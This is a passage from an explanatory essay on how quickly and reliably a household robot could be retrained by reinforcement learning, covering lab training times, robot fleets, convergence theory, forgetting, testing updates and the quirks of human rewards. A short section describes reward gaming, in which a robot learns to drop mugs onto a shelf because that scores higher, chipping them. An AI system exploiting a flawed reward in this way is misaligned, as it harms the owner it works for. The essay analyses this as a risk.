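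Yang and colleagues also trained a single policy on five tasks at once, which is closer to the household case because an update for one task could have damaged another. Overall success rose from 52% to 88% in two hours. On the two tasks it already did well, the robot finished with ten successes in ten. That is encouraging for an owner who worries about the glasses, but the robot kept practising all five tasks, so the experiment doesn't test what happens to skills left out of the practice. Progress was uneven here too. Stacking yellow on green went from 20% to 90%, while stacking green on yellow, nearly the same movement, went from 10% to 60%. With ten trials for each, chance could explain much of that difference.

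### The wider record

Other methods take anything from under an hour to several days of practice. Su and colleagues summarise the results that their competitors had reported:

- HIL-SERL came close to perfect success in 1 to 2.5 hours.
- ConRFT, which fine-tunes a smaller pretrained policy, averaged 96.3% after 45 to 90 minutes.
- RL-100 needed about 12 hours of robot operation per task, 5.3 of them online.
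- RL Token, which trains a small additional policy alongside a VLA, needed 400 to 1,000 episodes per task.
- RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues used for laundry and espresso, needed more than 1,000 episodes per task on average.

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each team chose its own tasks. Su and colleagues ran two of the methods, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, on the nine chemistry tasks, where they averaged 2.8% and 7.8% success. A third, Robo-Dopamine, had a reported success rate of 95.2% after 150 episodes but averaged 10% on the chemistry tasks. Those tasks were longer than the ones the rival methods were built for and started from more varied positions, and the rivals used smaller pretrained models or none. Researchers also tend to be better at tuning their own method than someone else's. Even so, the drop from 95% to 10% shows that a training time measured on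 one set of tasks may be a poor guide to another. There is no obvious reason why VLA-Precision should avoid a similar drop when another laboratory tries it on different tasks.

All of these systems had people nearby to help. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove most of that help in *Find Something You Can't Do*. In their system, FIND, a robot chooses its own practice tasks and a vision-language model scores them. The table compares FIND with the other recent studies, including the two fleets.

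| Study and tasks | Robots | Success before and after | Practice with rewards | Source of reward | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, nine laboratory tasks, one policy each | 1 per task | 67.8% (comparison policy without rewards); 98.3% | 23–87 min per task | Success or failure of the episode | 60–120 demonstrations per task; interventions |
| Yang and colleagues, four separate tasks | 1 | 0–15%; 70–100% | 1–2 h per task | Success or failure of the episode | 10 demonstrations per task; interventions |
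| Yang and colleagues, five tasks, one policy | 1 | 52%; 88% | 2 h | Success or failure of the episode | 150 demonstrations; interventions |
| Fang and colleagues, eight tasks, one policy | 1 | 55%; 71.9% | 456 episodes in a typical 6 h run | Vision-language model | 400 demonstrations; 30 scene recoveries in that run |
| Wang and colleagues, eight tasks, one policy | 16 | 0.76; 0.95 (average score) | 4 h, or about 60 robot-hours, plus training on stored data | Success or failure of the episode | 336.6 h of demonstrations; interventions |
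| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, five tasks, one policy each | 16–96 | 81.0%; 97.3% | Same time per robot at every fleet size | Operators' success labels | Demonstrations and interventions beforehand; manual resets |

The score of 0.95 for Wang and colleagues' fleet is only partly a success rate. For the four grocery tasks, it is the rate of complete success. For the four long tasks, such as making tea, it is the average mark per step, with half a mark for a step that needed a second try. The long tasks averaged 0.91. If a task had six independent steps that each either worked or failed, a success rate of 0.91 per step would produce a flawless episode only 57% of the time.

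### How interventions enter the training

HIL-SERL set the pattern for combining rewards with human help. An operator watches the robot practise, takes control when it is about to fail, and hands control back once the robot can continue safely. The program stores the operator's movements in the same memory as the robot's own and rewards both according to whether the episode succeeds. The value function therefore learns from the outcome, whoever was in control. If the mug owner guides the arm to the lower shelf once and presses thumbs-up, the program has its first rewarded lower-shelf episode that evening.

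Newer methods give the person's movements extra weight. Yang and colleagues draw half of every training batch from a store that holds the interventions and the 20 fastest successful episodes so far. They train the policy to reproduce recorded movements, giving more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. Su and colleagues draw half of each batch from human corrections and train the policy to imitate them. They also record the movement the robot was about to make when the person took over, and train the value function to rate the person's movement above it.

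RECAP handles interventions more simply, by tagging every human correction as positive. Other stretches of behaviour get that tag only if their estimated advantage is high. Wang and colleagues built their own version of RECAP for comparison and set its threshold so that 30% of the training data counted as positive. Two rounds of practice, each of about 60 robot-hours, raised the average score on their eight tasks from 0.76 to 0.85.

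Su and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time on four tasks. The full method ended at 96.25% success. Without the term that imitates successful and corrected behaviour, it ended at 20%, even though operators had to intervene for nearly twice as many steps. When the researchers kept imitation but replaced their careful use of the value estimates with a plain attempt to maximise them, success fell to 8.75%. A badly designed reward update can evidently undo what the demonstrations have taught. None of the variants learned from imitation alone, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from rewards and how much from people showing the robot what to do.

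A better estimate comes from comparisons with HG-DAgger, a method in which the robot imitates people's corrections without using rewards to judge individual actions. In Yang and colleagues' five-task experiment, HG-DAgger raised success from 52% to 70%, and RAPolicy raised it to 88% with fewer interventions. On Wang and colleagues' eight tasks, HG-DAgger raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.85, and the full method raised it to 0.95. In both cases, imitation achieved about half of the total gain. The second comparison is less controlled, because the full method also learned from hundreds of hours of stored failures and exploration that HG-DAgger couldn't use.

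The 96-robot project kept the two kinds of teaching in separate phases. Policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time, averaged over five tasks. Corrections from human operators raised that to 81.0%. The robots then began to learn from their own episodes, which operators labelled as successes or failures, and the average rose to 97.3%. The corrections therefore account for almost three-quarters of the improvement in percentage points, although the last phase cut failures by a larger proportion, from 19% to 2.7%. That phase used rewards in a simple way, because the program imitated successful episodes and never estimated a value.

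Human help doesn't guarantee fast learning, either. Yang and colleagues repeated the charger task with small changes to their algorithm and similar numbers of interventions. The original algorithm estimated future returns using only movements that had already been made, but one variant used the movement that the current policy would make next. A policy in training often outputs movements that no robot has tried, so the estimates of their value can be badly wrong, and each update passes the error on to earlier steps. This variant succeeded in 10% of attempts after 40 minutes and about 40% after two hours, while the original had reached 100% in half an hour.

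### What the stopwatch leaves out

The 45.8 minutes in Su and colleagues' headline result cover only the practice with rewards. Before that, people recorded 60 to 120 demonstrations for each task, and the program trained the whole network on them. If a demonstration takes as long as one of the final policy's episodes, recording alone adds 28 to 55 minutes, not counting the time to put things back.

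Operators also intervened during training by steering the robot. On the five tasks for which Su and colleagues tracked these interventions, operators steered for an average of 2,517 small movement steps per task. The maximum episode length on these tasks averaged 190 steps, so the steering equals roughly 13 full-length episodes per task. By the end of training, the operators had almost stopped intervening. Including both demonstrations and interventions, people had carried out each task about as many times as the robot practised it.

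The robots also relied on powerful computers. Su and colleagues trained on four data-centre graphics processors, and Yang and colleagues connected their robot to a remote server with eight high-end consumer ones. With old episodes to train on and fast hardware, a program can make thousands of updates while the robot is still moving, which is one reason so few episodes suffice. Su and colleagues found that a naive version of their training system, which reprocessed the camera images for every update, ran about eleven times slower. In a home, the manufacturer would probably supply this computing power over the internet, which would add to the cost but not prevent retraining.

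The short training times are still informative for a factory or a laboratory. An hour of practice on top of an hour or two of demonstrations is little time for a robot that will fit pipette tips for a year. But these times describe how fast a prepared system can improve with trained staff beside it, and that speed depends on more than the number of rewards.

### What a fleet shortens

The most obvious way to get more episodes into a day is to use several robots. Wang and colleagues used 16. Four restocked groceries, and three worked on each of the long tasks, which were making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes. All 16 shared one policy, and the only reward was a 1 at the end of a successful episode.

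While the robots work, the training program draws about half of every batch from their new episodes and the rest from older data. One network, the critic, estimates the value of each one-second stretch of movement in a given situation. A second network estimates the range of values that stored movements in that situation have had, because an average would hide a rare success among many failures. The program takes its target from the upper part of the range when the estimates agree closely, and from lower down when they are widely spread.

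The program then works out which small change to a movement would raise the critic's estimate and shifts the policy in that direction, while keeping it close to the policy learned from demonstrations. During the live phase, it changes only the part of the network that generates movements, not the part that interprets images and instructions. After every 50 training steps, it sends the new policy to all the robots. In an eight-hour run, a finished episode typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. If one robot spilled tea, that episode could affect the behaviour of the other 15 within minutes.

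The live phase took four hours, but the robots collected about 60 hours of experience. A single robot working eight hours a day would need more than a week to collect as much, though its episodes would be no less informative. In the eight-hour run, the fleet completed 1,604 episodes. At that pace, 60 robot-hours would contain about 750 episodes, or a little over 90 per task, which is close to the hundred or so that fit into one of Su and colleagues' sessions.

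Most of the improvement came before the four hours of live practice, when the researchers trained the policy with rewards on 652.5 hours of stored data. Just over half of this data was demonstrations, 188 hours came from operators who deliberately explored ways the tasks could go wrong, and the rest came from earlier policies. This offline training raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.88, and the live practice added another 0.07. On the long tasks, the two phases contributed about equally.

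A larger fleet may also improve the final result, but it's hard to separate the effect of the number of robots from that of the amount of experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports experiments in which each robot had the same collection time whatever the size of the fleet. A fleet of 96 therefore had about six times as much total collection time as a fleet of 16, and larger fleets generally did better. On the task of packing a phone and its accessories into a box, 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. Testing whether the variety of robots helps in itself would require comparing, say, 96 robots working for one hour with 16 robots working for six.

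The work of judging episodes grows with the fleet. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so 96 robots working without a break would finish about 38 episodes a minute. In this project, operators had to label every episode and reset every scene. A fleet can spread that work over many people, but it doesn't reduce the total unless something other than a person does the scoring.

Owners may also disagree. If half of them reward putting mugs on the upper shelf and half reward the lower one, a shared policy that has no information about which household it is in will learn a compromise that suits neither group. Training across the fleet could still teach the robots to reach any shelf reliably, which would leave each household with a smaller change to make.

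### Practice without an operator

A household robot could also practise while nobody is using it. FIND comes closest to this. Fang and colleagues gave one robot arm eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as putting a cube into a bowl and taking it out again. After each episode, a vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible from the table's current state and selects one, favouring those the robot has recently done badly. It then compares pictures taken before and after the attempt to judge whether the robot succeeded. The best of the five commercial models tested judged all 100 test pairs of pictures correctly.

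The VLA stays fixed. A small additional policy learns to adjust its movements, and the robot uses an adjustment only if the value function predicts that it will help. Averaged over five runs, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9% in separate tests judged by people.

In one typical run, the robot completed 456 episodes in six hours. Somebody had to rearrange the scene 30 times, once every 12 minutes on average, although nobody scored the episodes or steered the arm. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in a position it couldn't pick it up from, in seven it had left objects in an arrangement it couldn't separate, and in two it had pushed something out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

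FIND's six hours across eight tasks come to 45 minutes per task, almost exactly the average practice time in Su and colleagues' study. Robots in that study, with an operator on hand, reached about 98% success, whereas FIND removed a little over a third of its failures. The comparison is rough because FIND trained one policy for all its tasks, used fewer demonstrations for most of them, and ran on a single workstation. Still, the difference would be expected if much of the speed in the fastest studies comes from a person stepping in at the right moment.

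Fang and colleagues also point out that their robot could already perform each task some of the time, and that not every task has a natural reverse. Shelving a mug does, so the household robot could spend a night putting a mug on the lower shelf and taking it off again. It would make several hundred attempts by morning at FIND's pace, but it would need help about 30 times at FIND's rate of mishaps. Dropping a mug would also do more damage than dropping a cube.

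### An hour in somebody's kitchen

If each episode takes twenty seconds and returning the mug to the dishwasher takes ten more, an owner can run 100 episodes in 50 minutes. If the robot lets the owner guide its arm, and the manufacturer's servers update the policy as quickly as the laboratory systems do, the published results make it plausible that the robot would learn a new habit in one evening. This is the strongest objection to calling retraining slow, and it relies only on existing technology.

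This depends on the owner behaving like a laboratory operator. Operators are professionals who know when to take over, how to steer precisely and how to restore the scene to a useful starting position, and they practise one task until it's finished. An owner who only presses a button after the daily mug provides none of this, so training time still depends on the number of episodes needed, at one a day.

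In most of these studies, practice also made clumsy movements more precise, whereas the mug robot's movements are already precise and its plan is wrong. The closest published case is still Amin and colleagues' T-shirt experiment. Su and colleagues report that the method used there needs more than 1,000 episodes per task on average. That is over eight hours of continuous practice at thirty seconds per episode, or almost three years at one mug a day.

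It is less clear how well the results would hold in a home. In the 96-robot project, the test robots had contributed no training data, yet they succeeded in at least 93% of trials on every task. So a policy can carry over to another machine of the same model, at least when the tasks are set up on a table in the same way. Su and colleagues varied the positions of their objects, in most tasks within an area of 40 by 40 centimetres or less. A kitchen also changes with the light, the season and where people put things. Wang and colleagues say their training method includes no explicit safeguards for safe movement. Staff watching 16 robots can stop an arm that has learned something dangerous, but an owner who lets the robot practise overnight would have to rely on the manufacturer for that protection.

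## Is the robot certain to reach an acceptable standard?

The training times in the last section were measured on particular workbenches, but an owner needs to know whether the same will happen at home. Even if the mug owner scores every mug, never presses the wrong button and never changes their mind, the known theorems don't guarantee that a camera-driven robot will reach the standard of 19 mugs in 20. They cover much simpler learners, but their conditions show what can go wrong in a kitchen.

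### A guarantee for a learner with a table

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, studied a program that keeps a table with one number for every combination of situation and action. Each number *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the return from taking action *a* in situation *s* and making the best choices afterwards. After each step, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\big]$$

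This is the one-step update described earlier, except that it uses the highest entry for the next situation, *s′*, instead of the entry for the action the robot takes there. So the program can learn the value of good behaviour while the robot behaves clumsily or at random.

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its true value with probability 1 under four conditions. Rewards must stay within fixed limits. The robot must try every action in every situation infinitely often. The world must not change, so that the average reward and the chances of each next situation depend only on the current situation and action. Finally, the step sizes for each entry must satisfy

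$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

The proof uses an imaginary deck of cards, each recording one step the robot takes. The numbers in the table are the best achievable scores in a game played with that deck. As the deck grows, the rewards and outcomes on its cards come to match those of the real world, so the best play in the game becomes the best behaviour in the world. If the robot stops trying an action, the deck gains no new cards for it, and the game's rewards and outcomes for that action can stay inaccurate forever.

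The conditions on the two sums keep the steps from shrinking too fast or too slowly. A step size of 1/*n* at the *n*th visit satisfies both. If the steps were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the remaining error would be multiplied by 3/4, then 8/9, then 15/16 and so on, and half of the original error would always remain. A constant step size breaks the other condition, which is why the estimates in the earlier example kept wandering. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem in a form that a computer can check.

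### The same conditions in a kitchen

The hardest condition to meet is that the robot must keep trying every option forever. *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) shows that the robot can explore less and less over time, provided that it never stops trying each option. Suppose the mug robot picks a random shelf with probability 1/*n* on the *n*th mug. It never stops exploring, but at one mug a day it makes only about nine random choices in ten years. With eight shelves, it would try the lower one by chance about once in that time.

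The number of situations is an even bigger obstacle. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels, and no robot will see them all. Watkins and Dayan add that, in the setting they studied, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. A program can learn from less experience if it relies on more assumptions, such as that a mug's colour doesn't matter, but then the guarantee holds only if those assumptions are true.

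Shrinking step sizes make the robot slow to adapt when anything changes. With a step size of 1/*n* and a single choice, the estimate is the average of all the scores so far. After 1,000 scores of +1, the robot needs 1,000 scores of −1 to bring that average down to zero. A constant step size lets the robot adapt faster when the owner rearranges the cupboard, but the estimate no longer converges exactly. Even if nobody rearranges the cupboard, the world as the robot experiences it isn't fixed. Its gripper wears, the evening light changes with the season, and a closed cupboard door hides what is already on the shelf.

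The theorem also sets no deadline. An owner who waits two years without success has seen nothing that contradicts it.

### When a neural network replaces the table

Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly unless it stores its values in a table. In a neural network, the values of different situations share parameters, so correcting one value changes others. Sutton and Barto use the term "deadly triad" for the risky combination of function approximation (using shared parameters like these), bootstrapping (computing an estimate's target from other estimates) and off-policy learning (training a policy on data from different behaviour).

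*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) illustrates the danger with two situations. The robot moves from situation 1 to situation 2 and stays there. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The discount factor is 0.99, and 99% of the training data come from situation 1. The program represents the two values as *w* and 2*w*, where *w* is a single adjustable number, so setting *w* to zero would make both values exactly right.

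An update in situation 1 pulls *w* toward 0.99 × 2*w*, nearly twice its current size. Raising *w* also raises that target, so the estimate never reaches it. Updates in situation 2 pull *w* back down slightly, but they are too rare to stop the growth. With a step size of 0.1, *w* grows by about 9.7% per update on average, and starting from 1 it passes 10,000 within 100 updates. If the data matched how often the robot is actually in each situation, nearly all the updates would come from situation 2 and *w* would shrink to zero.

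The fastest robot systems in the last section combine stored episodes, human interventions and neural value functions, so most of them contain all three ingredients. Learning only from the current policy's own behaviour (on-policy training) reduces the risk of divergence but doesn't remove it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case where on-policy training also diverges.

Many programs avoid divergence, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes that several algorithms combine the three techniques successfully, which suggests that the theory is incomplete. Engineers often compute the targets from a slowly changing copy of the value function, called a target network. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a variant of Q-learning that uses such a copy, limits the size of the estimates and is provably stable.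 The proof covers linear function approximation, in which a value is a weighted sum of fixed features. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data, and some error remains if no weighted sum fits the true values.

If a robot earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, its value estimates are easy to cap at 1, because no true value can exceed that. The cap stops the estimates from growing without bound, but they can still be wrong. For example, if the value function gives every shelf a 1, the robot has no basis for choosing the lower shelf.

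### Stuck on the worse route

The usual guarantee for policy gradient methods is weaker than the one for tabular methods. Policy gradient methods converge to a stationary point if the objective is smooth and the gradient estimates are unbiased, a result that *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes as "folklore". At a stationary point, no tiny change to the policy improves the average reward to first order. The point can be the best policy, or it can be a local optimum, which is better only than nearby policies.

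Suppose a kettle stands between the dishwasher and the cupboard, and one adjustable number sets how far to the left or right of the kettle the robot's arm passes. On the left, a tap gets in the way of some mugs.

| Path of the arm | 30 cm left | 20 cm left | 10 cm left | Straight ahead | 10 cm right | 20 cm right | 30 cm right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs placed correctly | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 95% | 60% |

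A robot that starts 30 cm to the left improves until it passes at 20 cm, where it places 70% of the mugs correctly. A small move in either direction makes the results worse, so learning stops there. If the path varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the robot will reach a better path on the right less than once in a hundred billion attempts. Much larger variation would get it across, but the robot would hit the kettle many times first.

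The shelf example had no such trap, because the policy kept a separate preference for each shelf, so a poor start could delay the best choice enormously but not rule it out. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) identifies structural properties, shared by several classic control problems, under which every stationary point is optimal. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that one type of policy gradient reaches the best policy with very wide two-layer networks and independently drawn samples. Neither condition holds for a VLA, because it has many more layers and consecutive camera images from one robot are nearly identical.

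A local optimum can still be good enough. If the left-hand route worked for 97% of mugs, the owner would have no reason to care that the right-hand one worked for 99%.

### Settled, highest-scoring and good enough

A policy that has settled may not earn the highest possible reward, as the robot on the left of the kettle shows. A robot can also earn the highest possible reward and still fall short of the owner's standard, for instance if its gripper can't hold wet mugs, so no policy would place more than 90% of all mugs.

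The objective itself can make this happen. The common safeguard from the first section subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the old policy. If the program measures that departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice, the best policy for a single decision is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the old policy puts mugs on the lower shelf 1% of the time, and the owner gives a reward of 1 for that shelf and 0 for the upper one. At β = 0.2, the policy that maximises the objective puts only 60% of the mugs on the lower shelf, and more training won't change that. Reaching 95% requires a β of about 0.13 or less, and a β of 0.1 gives 99.6%. But a lower β also does less to preserve the way the robot handles glasses.

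A wrong reward causes a worse problem, because better learning then leads to worse behaviour. Suppose a camera gives a reward whenever a mug stands on the lower shelf. The robot gets 95% of mugs there intact if it lowers them gently. If it drops them from a few centimetres, it gets 99% there but chips one in ten. A program that reliably finds the highest reward will switch to dropping, since 0.99 is more than 0.95, while a weaker one might keep the gentle method. The owner counts a chipped mug as a failure, so the switch cuts the success rate from 95% to 89%.

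*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect from training robots with rewards for success alone. Policies that didn't build on one learned from demonstrations settled on faster, more aggressive movements that would be unsuitable for a real robot. Discounting encourages this because an earlier success earns a higher return, and the reward didn't penalise rough handling.

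### Skills that disappear during retraining

A robot may also learn to shelve mugs perfectly and become worse at something else. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a severe case in simulation, where researchers took a policy that had learned ten tasks and trained it on demonstrations of new ones. It reached 93% success on the new tasks, but its success on the original ten fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and six of them dropped to zero. On a real robot, training on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube made the policy worse at following instructions in general. It began to rely on the camera images and ignore the text.

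The researchers reduced the loss by having the robot generate its own demonstrations of the earlier tasks and mixing these into the training data. In the kitchen, the maker could have the robot record itself handling plates and glasses before each round of retraining. This takes robot time but no work from the owner, as long as the robot still does those tasks correctly when it records them.

These losses came from imitating demonstrations, and the evidence about training on rewards is more favourable. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting in VLAs trained on one set of real-world demonstrations after another. But it cites earlier work in which on-policy reinforcement learning that updated only a small share of the parameters largely avoided the problem. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) calls VLAs "natural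 continual learners" under reinforcement learning, and another paper is titled *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026).

On-policy training probably has the better record because it uses only movements the robot already makes, so each update stays close to the existing policy. But it needs many more episodes. On a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, Ankile and colleagues needed about 200,000 steps with an off-policy method and 40 million with an on-policy one. The systems that learn within an hour rely on stored episodes, so they may not match the record of on-policy training. An owner would need to check the glasses whichever method the maker used.

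### Wrong value estimates on real robots

Even when a value function doesn't diverge, its errors can mislead the policy. Training steers the policy toward the movement with the highest estimate, which is often too high. Suppose ten movements are all worth 0.5, and the value function's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will then average 0.65. With 1,000 movements, that average rises to about 0.82, although each movement is still worth 0.5.

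Modern policies make this worse because they plan a whole stretch of movement at once. For Ankile and colleagues' humanoid, one stretch consisted of 870 numbers. In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) blame inaccurate value estimates in these large action spaces for much of the instability they saw when training VLAs with rewards. In their tests, HIL-SERL learned the simple task of raising an arm to a target, but its success rate fluctuated as training continued. An update released during a dip would have made an owner's robot worse.

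Their own method, Hi-ORS, uses no value function. As in the 96-robot project, the program discards failed episodes and imitates those that a person labelled as successes, including any corrections made during them. A recorded success can't be an overestimate, as a prediction can, but a lucky success counts as much as a skilful one. The researchers warn that in an unpredictable setting this may favour risky behaviour that sometimes succeeds.

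On the hardest task tested, inserting a thin moisturiser package into a base, Hi-ORS reached 80% success after an hour and a half. Success was 60% when a learned classifier supplied the labels instead of a person. The researchers believe the rate was lower mainly because the classifier sometimes mistook a recovery in progress for a success. Without human corrections, success was zero. Each figure comes from only ten trials. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the classifier's lower success rate might be due to chance, but the difference between eight successes and none is too large for chance to explain.

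Ankile and colleagues tested a similar filter in simulation without human corrections. The method stayed stable but hardly improved on the original policy. The two studies suggest that filtering protects a robot from bad updates, but that new behaviour has to come from another source. The mug robot almost never uses the lower shelf by itself, so the filter would have almost no examples of that behaviour to keep.

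Ankile and colleagues instead kept the value function and limited what it could change. Like FIND, their method, ResFiT, freezes the original policy and trains a small second one to adjust its movements. This residual policy adds a correction at each step:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + a_t^{\text{res}}$$

ResFiT corrects one step at a time, so its value function doesn't have to evaluate 870 numbers at once. To reduce overestimation, it trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate from a random selection of them as its target. It also updates the policy less often than the value functions. In simulation, ResFiT's success rate came close to 100% on all five tasks, while on the harder ones several alternatives learned more slowly or dropped to zero success.

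On a real humanoid with five-fingered hands, ResFiT raised the success rate for picking up a woolly ball from 14% to 64% in 134 episodes, and for passing a package from one hand to the other from 23% to 64% in 343 episodes. These are big gains for so little practice, but a robot that fails more than one time in three is still far below the mug owner's standard.

Freezing the original policy also helps the owner, because if the retraining goes wrong, the maker can switch off the residual and restore the old behaviour exactly. But Ankile and colleagues say that their method can't discover fundamentally different strategies. A correction of a few centimetres may keep a mug from slipping, but it won't move the mug to the lower shelf if that shelf is 30 centimetres away. The limit that makes the learning stable could therefore also prevent the robot from learning what the owner wants.

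### Checking a new version takes episodes too

Since no theorem settles the matter, somebody has to test each new version, and a short test proves little. If a robot fails with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence, a faultless test must have at least

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

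trials. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 14%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless trials needed | At one mug a day | At 30 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 20 days | 10 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 2 months | 30 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 10 months | 2.5 hours |

The mug owner's standard of 19 in 20 corresponds to the middle row. If the robot fails once, the test needs 93 trials to support the same conclusion. A robot also has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. One that places 96% of mugs correctly meets the standard but has only a 9% chance of completing 59 trials without a mistake. For a robot at 99%, the chance is 55%.

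The best result in the last section, Su and colleagues' 177 successes in 180 trials, covers nine tasks with 20 trials each. This is strong evidence about the average success rate across the nine tasks, but much weaker evidence about any single task.

Protecting old skills takes even more trials. In an earlier example, an update aimed at mugs raised the share of misplaced glasses from 1% to 4%. A tester would have to try each version on roughly 330 glasses to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An owner could easily use the worse robot for months before noticing.

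Frequent updates add to the problem because each new version makes the old test results out of date. They also make it easier to choose a version that scored well by luck. Suppose a maker saves ten versions during training, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, and tests each on ten mugs. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 68%. If the maker releases that version because of its score, the owner still gets a robot that fails one time in five. A fresh test of the chosen version would usually reveal the mistake.

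Ankile and colleagues used a more careful comparison that a maker could adopt as a quality gate, a test that every new version must pass before release. For each trial, they arranged the objects at random and randomly labelled the old and new policies A and B. Both policies ran from the same starting position, and the evaluators learned which was which only afterwards. This keeps changes in lighting, easy starting positions and the evaluators' hopes from favouring one version. For the mug robot, the test should include plates and glasses, and the maker should keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails later.

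Such a gate conflicts with the fastest way of learning. The 16-robot fleet in the last section received a new policy after every 50 training steps, probably too often to test each version on 59 episodes. A maker with many robots could test a shared policy overnight, but only in its own test kitchens. Only trials in a particular home can show whether the robot uses the right shelf there.

### Can owners tell whether an update helped?

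The owner may be the only person who tests the robot. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) examined how well people do this kind of testing. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. Each participant watched an agent move around a small grid, where it earned points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step.

In each of five rounds, participants pointed out actions they disagreed with and said what the agent should have done. The program then chose the policy that best matched all the corrections so far from a set trained in advance. One group read that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side and could accept or reject the change. They watched the two policies either on the board where they had given feedback, on a random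 board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When updates took effect automatically, the new policy was better than the old one on the feedback board in 74% of cases, but better on average across 18 different boards in only 65%. So about a third of the updates brought no general improvement, even though the participants' corrections were clear and the program only had to choose among finished policies.

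People had trouble recognising those updates. When an update brought no improvement across the 18 boards, participants who watched the familiar board judged it correctly 42.0% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, even though they had been told explicitly that an update could make the agent worse. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference judged such updates correctly 72.7% of the time. Agents in this group also ended with a higher average score (9.77) than agents in the group whose updates took effect automatically (8.11).

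Participants didn't notice how much the choice of board mattered. The groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and those who had seen the familiar board gave higher ratings for how well they could see the effect of their own feedback. They were right about that one board, where they were good at judging the change. Similarly, the mug owner is satisfied to see the next mug go to the lower shelf but learns nothing from it about the glasses.

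The study used corrections instead of rewards, and its grid is far simpler than a kitchen. Solomon and colleagues also knew the correct score for every board, which let them find the most revealing one. A household robot doesn't have that information about its owner's wishes. Its maker could still run the old and new versions in simulation and show the owner a few scenes in which they act differently. If the new version puts a wine glass where the mugs go, the owner can reject the update after seeing that one scene.

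## What goes wrong when the reward comes from a person?

The guarantees in the last section rest on the usual theory, which treats the owner's scores as samples of a fixed reward function *R*(*s*, *a*). The average score for an action *a* in a situation *s* must therefore stay the same, however well or badly the robot has behaved so far. The theory also assumes that each score concerns something the robot has already done, and that a higher total means better behaviour. Experiments with human trainers contradict all these assumptions, although people often manage to teach the robot anyway.

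### Hints and encouragement

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. She learned by Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants could use the mouse to send a score between −1 and +1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the score was about it. The researchers told participants that the scores were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

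Many participants used the scores to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf isn't an achievement, so the researchers concluded that these people were hinting at what Sophie should pick up next. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object-specific scores to the object Sophie had just used.

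The program couldn't use a hint because it treated every score as an ordinary reward, so a press that meant "take the bowl" strengthened whatever Sophie had just done. Similarly, if the mug robot's owner presses thumbs-up to mean "that one" as the arm reaches the lower shelf, but the arm keeps rising, the program may reward the movement that carried the mug past that shelf.

Participants also gave far more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of their scores were positive, and most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been encouraging her, and several participants said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have stopped using punishment because it had no visible effect. The study can't separate these explanations.

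All but one of the 18 participants still taught Sophie the task. The robot was simulated, so it could fail at baking a cake any number of times, which gave the program many chances to recover from misplaced rewards. The researchers had also set the discount factor γ at 0.75, so rewards counted for much less the later they came. With a higher γ, so much praise could have done more damage.

### Praise that keeps a robot going in circles

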